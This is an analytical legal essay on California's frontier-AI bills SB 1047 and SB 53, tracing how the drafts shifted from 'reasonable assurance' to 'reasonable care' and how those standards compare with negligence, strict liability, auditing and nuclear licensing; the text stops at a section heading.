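# From Reasonable Assurance to Reasonable Care to Disclosure: California's SB 1047 and SB 53

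## Background: standards of care, frontier models and the two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) and Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), two California bills about the safety of the most capable AI systems. The Legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have held developers accountable for how carefully they guarded against catastrophes such as a biological attack or the sabotage of critical infrastructure. SB 53 became law in 2025. It requires developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, but does not impose a general duty of care.

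Lawyers had terms to distinguish rules about how people behave, rules about what results, and rules that only require people to disclose what they are doing long before large AI models existed.

### Negligence

Since 1872, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714* has made everyone responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. Courts now mostly call this standard "reasonable care", and an injured person enforces the duty by suing for negligence. The section confirms that the duty covers the design, distribution and marketing of firearms, and it does not exempt software companies.

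Suppose a car's brakes fail, the car hits a pedestrian, and she sues the manufacturer. To win a negligence claim, she must establish four elements: duty (the manufacturer owed care to people like her), breach (it fell short of that care), causation (the breach led to her injury) and damage (she suffered harm). The standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), lists only three: the defendant was negligent, the plaintiff suffered harm, and the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing it. It omits duty because the judge decides that element, while the jury normally decides breach.

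Jurors deciding breach get little guidance beyond a general standard. Under the companion instruction, Justia's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, a person is negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something that such a person would do. The Judicial Council of California quotes the reason appeal courts have mostly declined to be more exact: "What would be ordinary care in one case might be negligence in another." The standard therefore adapts to new technology without amendment, but a company may not learn what care was required until a jury returns a verdict.

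A negligence claim requires careless conduct that causes an injury. If a car's brakes fail and the car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian loses a negligence claim against the manufacturer if it designed and inspected the brakes as a careful manufacturer would. A careless manufacturer whose brakes happen to hold can't be sued for negligence either, because nobody has been injured.

The duty of care has limits, some of which bear directly on AI. A defendant generally has no duty to protect people from third parties unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. A developer would certainly raise this limit if a stranger used its model to build a weapon, and the plaintiff would reply that the developer created the danger, which can restore the duty. The duty also generally doesn't cover purely financial loss. In 2019, the California Supreme Court held that a gas company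 whose facility leaked had no duty in negligence to guard against economic losses that came without injury to persons or property.

Judges can also remove the duty from a whole class of cases. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court treated section 1714 as the general rule and listed considerations that might justify an exception, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the conduct was connected with it, and how much of a burden the duty would impose. A recent decision applied these considerations to research under scientific uncertainty.

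The plaintiffs in that case had taken an HIV drug made by Gilead Sciences and said it had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. They conceded that the drug was not defective. They alleged that Gilead had a safer compound, shelved it in 2004 to protect sales, and brought it to market only in 2015. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Justice Groban (2026) wrote for the state's Supreme Court, over one dissent, that no duty of care applied to that decision. In 2004 the comparison between the two drugs rested on a two-week trial with 30 patients, and drug makers as a class could not reliably know so early which of two drugs was safer. A general negligence standard would encourage juries to second-guess research decisions made with incomplete information.

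An AI developer sued over a model it had released would be in a weaker position than Gilead, which was sued over a drug it had held back. Still, the decision shows that the default duty of care may not apply where the science is unsettled, as it is in much of AI safety. Groban also notes that statutes and regulations may define what reasonable care means in a particular field. A legislature that wants developers to owe a duty of care therefore has a reason to put that duty in a statute, even though section 1714 already covers everyone.

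### Strict liability and disclosure duties

The pedestrian can also recover without proving fault. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the California Supreme Court repeated its rule from the year before that a manufacturer is "strictly liable in tort" when it puts a product on the market with a defect that injures someone. The jury instruction for manufacturing defects, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025), requires proof that the defendant made or sold the product, that the defect was there when the product left the defendant's hands, and that the defect was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. A jury that found all three would have to find for the pedestrian, even if it believed that the factory had inspected its products with great care.

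Even under strict liability, the plaintiff has to prove a defect, and a manufacturer is not liable if an unforeseeable misuse of the product was the sole cause of the harm. Strict liability also resembles negligence more closely when the complaint is about a product's design. Under one test that Groban describes, the jury weighs the gravity and likelihood of the danger against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design, which is close to asking what a careful designer would have done. Strict liability is still much closer than negligence to a rule about outcomes, because the manufacturer's good conduct is no defence.

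A disclosure duty differs from both. For example, a law might require car makers to publish their plans for testing brakes and to report failures to the state. A company would break this law if it published no plan, however good its brakes were, but it could comply by honestly publishing a weak one. Such a rule improves safety indirectly, if at all, by giving customers, regulators and legislators information they can act on.

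Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 roughly as a way to start with transparency and build the evidence for later regulation. It also calls the law's catastrophic-risk standard a "duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". That goes too far if "duty of care" has its negligence-law meaning, because a duty to describe one's precautions sets no minimum level of precaution.

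### Remedies, and acting before or after harm

When a defendant commits a violation, a court can order it to pay damages, which compensate the people it hurt, or a civil penalty, which goes to the public and can be due even when nobody was hurt. The court can also issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the March 2024 text of SB 1047 offered versions of all three, up to an order to delete a model.

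Negligence requires damage, so an ordinary negligence suit cannot succeed until an injury has occurred. This is tolerable with cars because accidents are frequent and mostly small, insurers pay for them, and manufacturers learn something from each verdict that they can use in the next design. With a catastrophe, the first lawsuit might follow the worst event, and the losses might exceed everything the developer owned. Raising the threatened judgment beyond the developer's assets does not increase its incentive to be careful, because it could not pay the extra amount.

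Pre-harm enforcement means taking legal action over unsafe practice before anyone gets hurt. The case for it is that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late", as Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote in a passage quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill would make developers engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The committee answered that the heads of several leading AI companies had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That is a fair answer to the charge that legislators had invented the danger, but it is less useful to a judge who must decide, with no accident to examine, whether a company's tests were good enough.

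Judging whether a company was careful enough is also hard after an accident. Groban warns of hindsight bias, quoting an earlier case: "with hindsight, everything is foreseeable." A jury that knows about the disaster may struggle to believe that a careful company could have failed to foresee it.

### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

Both bills target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In spring 2024, the committee gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples. Because "most capable" doesn't work as a legal test, both bills rely mainly on a threshold of 10^26 computing operations during training.

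An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (The usual abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operation.) Training a model consists of an enormous quantity of such steps, which gradually adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes out almost exactly on the line:

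6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26

A laptop that managed a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to perform 10^26 operations. The early text of SB 1047 also regulated computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that speed would need just under twelve days at full speed, but real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month or more is more realistic.

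The bill set its threshold by training compute mainly because nobody can tell how dangerous a model is until it is tested, and a law that covers only models already known to be dangerous applies too late. Developers can calculate compute in advance. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Wiener argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, though performance on any single task is harder to forecast. The largest models at the time had used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. Tests suggested that those models lacked the capabilities the bill targeted but showed warning signs. Any model above the threshold would be larger than any yet tested, and Wiener thought it prudent to check such models before release. President Biden's executive order on AI had used the same figure for its reporting rules.

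A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce predicted that the threshold would be obsolete within a year, forcing the Legislature to change the law again. It also argued that size is a poor proxy for risk, so the bill would burden large models developed responsibly and miss small ones developed maliciously. The first objection now looks weaker in one respect, because SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold. The second is harder to dismiss. Compute predicts general ability, but a small model built for a harmful purpose could fall far below the threshold. The best defence is that the threshold only determines who has to look for danger, and doesn't imply that every model below it is safe.

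SB 1047's drafters foresaw that training methods would become more efficient, so early versions of the bill also covered models that could be expected to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations on common benchmarks. The committee thought this was unclear, as it left open who would decide which benchmarks were common.

Computing gets cheaper, so a training run that only a giant company can afford today may be affordable for a university laboratory in some years. A threshold based only on the number of computing operations would therefore cover more small developers over time. Adding a threshold in dollars addresses this problem. Later versions of SB 1047 added a minimum training cost of $100 million, and SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings estimates that SB 53 reaches about five to eight companies. It also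 reports that critics worry companies might stay just below a threshold or structure their business to avoid crossing it.

### The people and the dates

Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 (LegiScan, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). In November 2026 he won the seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi is leaving, according to a CBS News projection (*San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026).

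In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside organizations that back it and often help draft it, while its "author" is the legislator who carries it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the research group behind the extinction statement; Encode Justice, which began as a youth movement on AI policy; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

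The Attorney General, whom voters elect separately from the governor, is the state's chief law officer and the main enforcer under both bills.

Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. In September 2026 he signed further laws, on independent organizations that assess AI systems and on a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). A week later he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). That November, voters elected Xavier Becerra to succeed him (Kuang, *It's official*, 2026). Newsom's office has continued the work since the election, publishing *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026)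 on 18 November.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 2 April 2024 | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it, 9–0 |
| 21 May 2024 | Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 2 July 2024 | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it, 9–1 |
| August 2024 | Amendments replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care"; the Legislature passes the bill |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
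| June 2025 | The governor's expert group publishes its report on frontier AI |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| September 2026 | Newsom signs the laws on independent verification organizations and AI auditors |
| 18 September 2026 | Newsom issues Executive Order N-9-26 |
| 3 November 2026 | Voters elect Becerra governor |
| 18 November 2026 | California releases next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight |

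## The first drafts of SB 1047: ruling out danger, then giving reasonable assurance

In February 2024, SB 1047 required a developer to determine whether it could rule out a dangerous capability in its model. By late June, it called for a safety plan that gave good grounds for believing the developer's models would pose no unreasonable risk. The change took several versions. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended texts dated 5 June, 20 June and 3 July, and these followed several earlier Senate versions.

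| Version | What the developer needed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | To be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | A "positive safety determination", which lifted most of the bill's duties |
| 16 April | The same | The same relief, renamed a "limited duty exemption" and now optional |
| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability | Limited duty exemption |
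| 20 June | A safety and security protocol giving "reasonable assurance" of no "unreasonable risk" | No exemption for anyone |

### The positive safety determination

As introduced, the bill required a developer to determine, before training a covered model (one above the bill's computing threshold), whether it could make a positive safety determination. It could do so only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one.

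A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to bring about a critical harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. The bill listed the harms: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million of damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a human did them; and other threats of comparable severity.

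The developer also had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for what other people might do to the model after its release from training, such as train it further, remove its safeguards, connect it to tools or build it into other software. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The developer therefore had to rule out that anyone could turn the model into one that would help with a weapon, even if the finished model refused to.

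A developer that made the determination had to send the Frontier Model Division a certificate explaining its basis, under penalty of perjury. The bill would have created this office in the state's Department of Technology.

The bill also let a developer make the determination by comparison, if its model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had a determination, or than a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that in principle only the organizations training the most powerful models would have to make the determination without such a comparison.

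Developers that couldn't make the determination could still train a model, but they had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety and security protocol. After training, they had to test the model and could try again to make the determination. If they failed again, they could still release the model with reasonable safeguards. They could not train or release a model while an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

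People who later argued about the bill often overlooked that developers had to exclude the possibility of danger only to get an exemption. To go ahead without one, they had to meet the looser condition about unreasonable risk. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought most developers would probably be unable to rule out danger before training, and didn't regard that as a defect.

"Reasonable assurance" already appeared in the February text, though less prominently. A non-exempt developer's protocol had to give reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms. The bill did not define the phrase.

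### From excluding a possibility to giving assurance

The first amendments, in place by the Senate committee's April hearing, excused some good-faith errors in the determination. A developer that made such an error counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties.

The amendments of 16 April renamed the "positive safety determination" a "limited duty exemption". The new name was more accurate, because the old one sounded like an official finding that a model was safe, and the provision only decided which duties applied. The amendments also changed "shall" to "may", so a developer no longer had to consider whether it qualified. The test was still whether the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability.

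That changed in the text of 5 June, after the bill had passed the Senate. A developer now qualified if it could "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The drafters added a definition, but specified only that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

The new test was easier to meet, though it was unclear by how much. The old wording required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model "may come close" to a hazardous capability. "Reasonably" softened the duty to exclude but did not make any remaining possibility acceptable, and "may" meant the developer had to exclude even the possibility that the model might come close. The June wording required good grounds to believe that it would not.

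The same text introduced a small circularity between two definitions. It measured a hazardous capability against what people could do without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", but a model qualified for the exemption only if it had no hazardous capability. The drafters probably meant to compare a new model with a world in which people already had the exempted ones. The problem lasted about two weeks, until the exemption was removed.

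### The catch-22

The California Chamber of Commerce and its coalition had objected since the spring that the exemption was impossible to obtain. A developer has to train a model before testing it, but the coalition read the bill as forbidding training until the developer had determined that the model was safe. The coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop anyone from training frontier models.

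The Senate committee answered that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer had to determine *whether* it could make the determination, and if it could not, it could still train the model under the protocol. This reading was correct even for the February text, and it was hard to dispute after April because the whole process had become optional. The Chamber kept making the coalition's argument, updating its terms as the bill changed.

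It had more success in the Assembly. In its analysis for the 18 June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the catch-22 passage approvingly to explain why the exemption put developers in "an impossible position". The committee found it confusing that developers should certify a model before it existed.

The Assembly committee conceded too much on this point. The bill let a developer claim the exemption after training, based on tests. Before training, the comparison with weaker models gave a developer behind the frontier something definite to certify. The coalition was right only about a developer at the frontier, which would have had almost no evidence about a model larger than any yet built. That developer could not have claimed the exemption in advance, which was consistent with the bill's logic.

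The committee's second reason was better. The bill rested on the idea that models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power are inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely on the developer's word. The committee abolished the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would now have to write a protocol and assess its model before using or releasing it.

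The Chamber had presumably hoped for an easier exemption. Instead, its members lost the only exemption from the bill's main duties, which mostly hurt developers somewhat behind the leaders. Under the earlier text, such a company could have pointed to a stronger model that already had an exemption. After June, it had to do the full assessment even for a model that nobody expected to be dangerous. It could still argue in its protocol that the model was too weak to do much harm, but that argument was no longer enough to exempt it.

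### Foreseeable risks, and who had to find them

A developer could not claim the exemption on the basis of an unreasonable determination. A determination was unreasonable if it was wrong because the developer had ignored "reasonably foreseeable" risks or weaknesses in its tests. Under the February text, a risk counted as foreseeable if someone else had identified it by the time the developer released the model. That could be another developer of a comparable model, the US AI Safety Institute, the Frontier Model Division, or a testing or standards organization that the institute or the division had cited.

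This clause said "if", not "only if". Read literally, another organization's discovery was enough to make a risk foreseeable, and a court could still have found other risks foreseeable in the ordinary way. Reading it as "only if" would have made it a safe harbour, since nobody could have blamed a developer for missing a danger that no one else had found. But the clause referred to any *other* developer, so on that reading a company that discovered a danger in its own laboratory and ignored it could have called that danger unforeseeable. A judge would have had good reason to avoid such a result.

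Even on the literal reading, parts of the clause were harsh. It applied even if the other developer had not published its findings, so a court could have held a company responsible for overlooking a rival's confidential test results. The cut-off was the model's release, although the company might have certified the model many months earlier, before training.

The clause disappeared in June along with the exemption, because it served only to determine when an exemption was unreasonable. The rules on outside guidance were weakened at the same time. In February, a developer without a determination had to "implement all covered guidance", which included industry best practices as well as official documents. The coalition complained that nobody knew what would count. Under the committee's text, developers only had to "consider" applicable guidance from the Division, the National Institute of Standards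 and Technology and other reputable standard-setting organizations.

Deleting the clause meant that a rival's secret findings no longer automatically made a risk foreseeable, but also that a developer could no longer argue that it wasn't responsible for a risk until someone else had identified it. Whether the developer should have foreseen a danger became part of the general question of whether the risk was unreasonable. This mattered most to the leading company, which might be the first to build a model with some new capability and so have no comparable developer to identify the risk before it did.

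### What the June wording required

Under the committee's text, following a protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a covered model, or a derivative of one, posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". "Unreasonable risk" sets how much danger is tolerable, and "reasonable assurance" sets how sure the developer must be that the danger is no greater than that.

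In symbols, let *r* be the chance that the model causes or enables a critical harm, *r\** the highest chance that would still be reasonable, and *c* the degree of confidence required. The protocol then has to justify the claim that

P(*r* ≤ *r\**) ≥ *c*

Full certainty would be *c* = 1, and practical certainty would be just below 1. The bill's definition put *c* below both but gave no lower bound for *c* and no figure for *r\**.

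Suppose, with invented numbers, that any chance above 1 in 10,000 is unreasonable. One laboratory estimates the chance for its model at 1 in 100,000, but it has tested the model for only a few days, and a well-informed outsider could easily believe the chance is 1 in 1,000. The estimate is low enough, but the laboratory needs better evidence to give reasonable assurance. A second laboratory studies its model for a year and is confident that the chance is close to 1 in 1,000. That risk is unreasonable however well it has been measured, so the laboratory needs better safeguards or a weaker model.

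The rest of the sentence had consequences as well:

- "If followed" made the assurance a property of the plan. A developer with an excellent plan that it ignored would have broken a separate duty to implement the protocol as written.
- "Causing or enabling" covered a model that did damage on its own and a model that helped a person do it.
- "Critical harm" kept ordinary accidents, fraud and bias out of the duty, however likely they were.
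- "Derivative" covered copies that other people had modified, up to a limit.

The committee also changed how the bill treated harms that people could cause without a covered model. The old text counted a harm only if it would have been significantly harder to cause without one. That test might have excluded a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, because the robot's maker "could just as easily have picked up a knife". The new text excluded only harms from information that was otherwise publicly accessible. The committee admitted that this was imperfect, for instance because the public information might have come from another advanced AI system.

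More significantly, the bill now referred to risk throughout, whereas the exemption had depended on capability. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen could never have qualified for the exemption, however well its developer guarded it. Under the June standard, the developer could count its safeguards, provided they were good enough to reduce the risk.

Along with the protocol, the bill included a ban. Its earlier text told developers to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee looked up "refrain" in the Merriam-Webster dictionary and worried that the word might only require a developer to try its best. Its amendment made the ban explicit by saying that a developer "shall not" use or release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable a critical harm".

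The ban depended on the risk itself and did not mention reasonable assurance, whereas the protocol clause depended on the developer's grounds for confidence. A developer might therefore have written a protocol that gave reasonable assurance, followed it faithfully, and still have released a model that turned out to pose an unreasonable risk. The text allowed a court to find that this developer had broken the law. A court might instead have held that a risk is unreasonable only in light of what the developer could have known, which would have made the ban consistent with the protocol clause.

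The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) asked Wiener that summer: "What's an unreasonable risk? Who decides what's reasonable?" Under the bill, the developer would decide first, by writing its protocol, and a court would make the final decision if the Attorney General sued. In April, the Senate committee had doubted whether the bill could be interpreted reliably, because so many of its definitions relied on reasonableness, and had asked for concrete benchmarks. The bill was deliberately open-ended because Wiener argued that nobody could yet specify the right practices in detail. This was a fair description of the science in 2024, but developers still lacked the benchmarks the committee had requested.

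### Reasonable assurance in auditing and nuclear licensing

The phrase "reasonable assurance" has a long history in two other fields. Auditors use it for the confidence they must reach before signing off a company's accounts. American and international auditing standards define it as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Auditors examine samples, and well-hidden fraud can deceive even a careful auditor, so a proper audit may still miss a serious misstatement. A lower level, "limited assurance", applies to reviews in which the accountant reports only that they found nothing to suggest a problem.

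American securities law gives a related phrase a positive definition. Public companies must keep accounting controls that provide "reasonable assurances" on matters such as whether management authorized each transaction. Since 1988 the statute has defined this as the degree of assurance that would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". SB 1047 had no positive definition, though a court might have arrived at a similar one.

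The nuclear version is closer in substance. Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grants an operating licence, it must find reasonable assurance that the plant can run "without endangering the health and safety of the public". The rule on construction permits requires reasonable assurance that the plant can operate "without undue risk" to the public, and its two-part structure is almost the same as that of the June text. In 1976 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the phrase "reasonable assurance" requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

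Nuclear regulators also faced a version of the Chamber's catch-22 in the 1950s, when the Atomic Energy Commission let a company start building an experimental reactor near Detroit before anyone had settled whether it could run safely. Labour unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the commission, ruling that it could allow construction on a provisional safety finding and wait to make a definitive one until the company applied to operate the plant. SB 1047's early drafts had a similar sequence, with one assessment before training and another afterwards, and the Assembly committee could have defended it instead of calling it impossible.

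The bill's definition refers to neither field, and its wording isn't good evidence that the drafters borrowed from either. The disclaimer of full certainty resembles what auditors say about their own work, and "unreasonable risk" resembles "undue risk", but lawyers who wanted to answer critics complaining about certainty could have chosen the same words independently.

The bill would have adopted the phrase "reasonable assurance" without the institutions that give it meaning in auditing and nuclear regulation. An auditor is independent of the company, follows detailed standards, and checks for material misstatements, which are a defined category. A nuclear regulator makes its own finding before a plant may run, using technical rules developed over decades. Under SB 1047, developers would have assessed their own models with methods that were still being invented. The June text required a certificate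 from an accredited outside auditor, but only starting in 2028.

### Did developers have to prove that their models were safe?

Critics most often argued that no developer could meet the standard. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* argued that the limited duty exemption would make developers "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. Caltech researchers called the required degree of confidence "virtually impossible". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and former Google researcher, wrote that coders would have to "predict every possible use of their model". Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress sided with Li. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill, calling it "a positive and reasonable step".

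The startup accelerator Y Combinator made the strongest claim, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) described the threat more accurately, listing possible imprisonment for *misrepresenting* a model's capabilities.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) replied that these critics had misdescribed the bill. When the Caltech letter came out, the bill already contained the sentence disclaiming full and practical certainty. On the risk of jail, Brookings noted that perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false as true, and that prosecutors rarely charge it. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, made the same point to the investors: "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance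 are not perjury."

Brookings was right that the June text did not require a guarantee or require anyone to foresee every use of a model. The critics had a better case against the February text, where "exclude the possibility" does sound like a demand for proof, but they exaggerated what it required. The phrase set the test for an exemption, and a developer that failed the test could still train and release its model. The R Street letter at least addressed the exemption, whereas Li, by Brookings' account, objected after the June amendments had removed it.

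The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) gave Wiener a more careful answer on 2 August. It accepted that he was "generally correct" about perjury, but complained that company officers would have to swear to matters that can only be estimated, such as the risk that a protocol might not be enough to prevent a critical harm. It said they might be prosecuted for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". That isn't persuasive, because an honest omission is not a knowing lie. But the firm also predicted that lawyers would tell their clients to list every conceivable risk, burying the useful information, and it cited research that had found this problem in financial disclosures. This objection did not depend on the perjury penalty, so it still applied after the penalty was removed.

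Two other difficulties remain without the word "prove." First, Brookings agrees that the full capabilities of frontier models are hard to bring out and that good methods for doing so are still developing. If a test finds no dangerous capability, the model may lack it, or the testers may have missed it. A developer therefore could not know how much testing would amount to reasonable assurance, and the definition specified only that the standard was less than practical certainty. Second, Brookings thinks the phrase probably demanded more than reasonable care, the standard that replaced it in August, and had less legal history behind it. The phrase does have less history in tort law, but auditors and nuclear regulators have used it for decades.

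The other difficulty concerns derivative models, and here the Assembly committee nearly agreed with the critics. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a modified copy of its model until someone had fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computing power that made a model "covered". The committee compared this threshold with evidence about fine-tuning. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens. According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's reported training data.

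So someone else could alter a model with a tiny fraction of the effort needed to shift responsibility away from its developer. The committee described the developer as "guaranteeing the safety" of the model under every alteration below that threshold, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible." Its remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold starting in 2027.

A company that publishes its model for download cannot watch how people fine-tune it or refuse them, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers. Brookings reports that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Safeguards built into such a model would therefore have done very little to provide reasonable assurance. The company would have had to show that the model was not dangerous even without them, which is nearly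 what the February draft had required for a positive safety determination.

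## The August 2024 amendments: reasonable care replaces reasonable assurance

On 15 August 2024, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 with amendments by Wiener that replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care". The amendments also deleted the definition of "reasonable assurance", which had said that the term did not mean full or practical certainty. They listed factors for a court to consider but did not define "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate passed it the next day.

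### The July and final texts compared

Section 22603 contained the developer's main duties. The table compares LegiScan's text of 3 July with the enrolled text, the version both houses passed and sent to the governor.

| Clause | 3 July | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol, (a)(3)(A) | Following it "provides reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk | Carrying it out would satisfy the "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" such a model |
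| Testing, (a)(3)(C) | "Specific tests and test results" that would give reasonable assurance of no unreasonable risk | A "testing procedure" that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether there is one |
| Other precautions, (a)(8) | "Implement other reasonable measures" | "Take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures" |
| Safeguards before release, (b)(2), later (b)(3) | "Implement reasonable safeguards" | "Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" |
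| Tracing harm to the model, (b)(3), later (b)(4) | "Ensure, to the extent reasonably possible" | "Take reasonable care to ensure, to the extent reasonably possible" |
| Ban, (c) | No commercial or public use if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm | No release, and almost no internal use, if there is an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" one |

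The July version of this section used "reasonable assurance" only in the protocol and testing clauses. In the next three rows, care language replaced wording that already required only reasonable measures or effort. The change still softened the duty slightly, because a developer told to "implement reasonable safeguards" has to end up with them, whereas one told to take reasonable care to implement them could comply with a careful attempt that failed.

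The amendments also changed the testing clause. Under the July version, a developer had to set a written pass mark for its tests before training. The enrolled text required only a written testing procedure at that stage. Before release, the developer had to record the tests it had run and their results, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that testing is iterative and developers may be unable to specify tests in advance. That is true, but a developer would also find it harder to lower a pass mark set before training if the finished model missed it.

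The protocol clause in the enrolled text also refers to "the developer's duty to take reasonable care" to avoid producing a dangerous model, as though another clause had created that duty. No clause does so in those words, though clause (a)(8) comes closest. The enforcement section mentions reasonable care "as required in Section 22603", so the drafters evidently believed section 22603 imposed the duty. A court could also have read the protocol clause as referring to the duty every Californian already has under negligence law.

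### A careful developer that is still unsure

Reasonable assurance concerns how confident a developer can justifiably be in the result, while reasonable care concerns how the developer behaved. A careful developer can usually meet both standards, because careful work is what justifies confidence. But when the science is too weak for careful work to justify confidence, a developer can take reasonable care and still lack reasonable assurance.

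Suppose, again with invented numbers, that any chance of critical harm above 1 in 10,000 is unreasonable. A developer tests its new model for six months, pays outside biologists and security experts to attack it, and fixes every weakness they find. The developer is then 90% confident that the chance of critical harm is about 1 in 100,000. But the model may have an ability that the tests missed, so the developer sees a 10% probability that the chance is 1 in 5,000, which is above the limit.

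The July text gave no figure for how confident a developer had to be, so a court would have had to decide whether 90% was enough. If the court required 95%, the developer's plan would have failed despite six months of diligent testing. The developer would have needed better tests, or safeguards strong enough to work even if the pessimistic estimate was right.

Under the care clauses, the court would have asked whether a reasonably careful developer would have done more. If no better test existed and no further safeguard was worth its cost, this developer would have met its duty, and the public would have borne the remaining risk.

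Care still means more than effort, because it depends on the size of the danger. In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula: leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the loss. California jurors don't have to calculate anything, but the formula shows how the standard behaves when a harm is very large and very unlikely. Averaging the developer's two estimates gives

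*P* = 0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/5,000 = 0.000029

or about 1 in 34,000. For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the formula would require any precaution that removed the risk for less than $29 million. For one costing $500 million, the smallest amount of damage that counted as critical harm, it would require only those costing less than $14,500. So reasonable care could demand a great deal of an AI developer, but only from a judge or jury willing to take the worst case seriously.

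The change also affected what the Attorney General would have had to prove. He could have shown that a plan gave too little assurance by pointing to a gap in the evidence, such as a dangerous ability that nobody could reliably test for. Showing a lack of care would normally have required him to identify something the developer should have done but didn't, which is difficult in a field where nobody yet knows what works.

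### The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk

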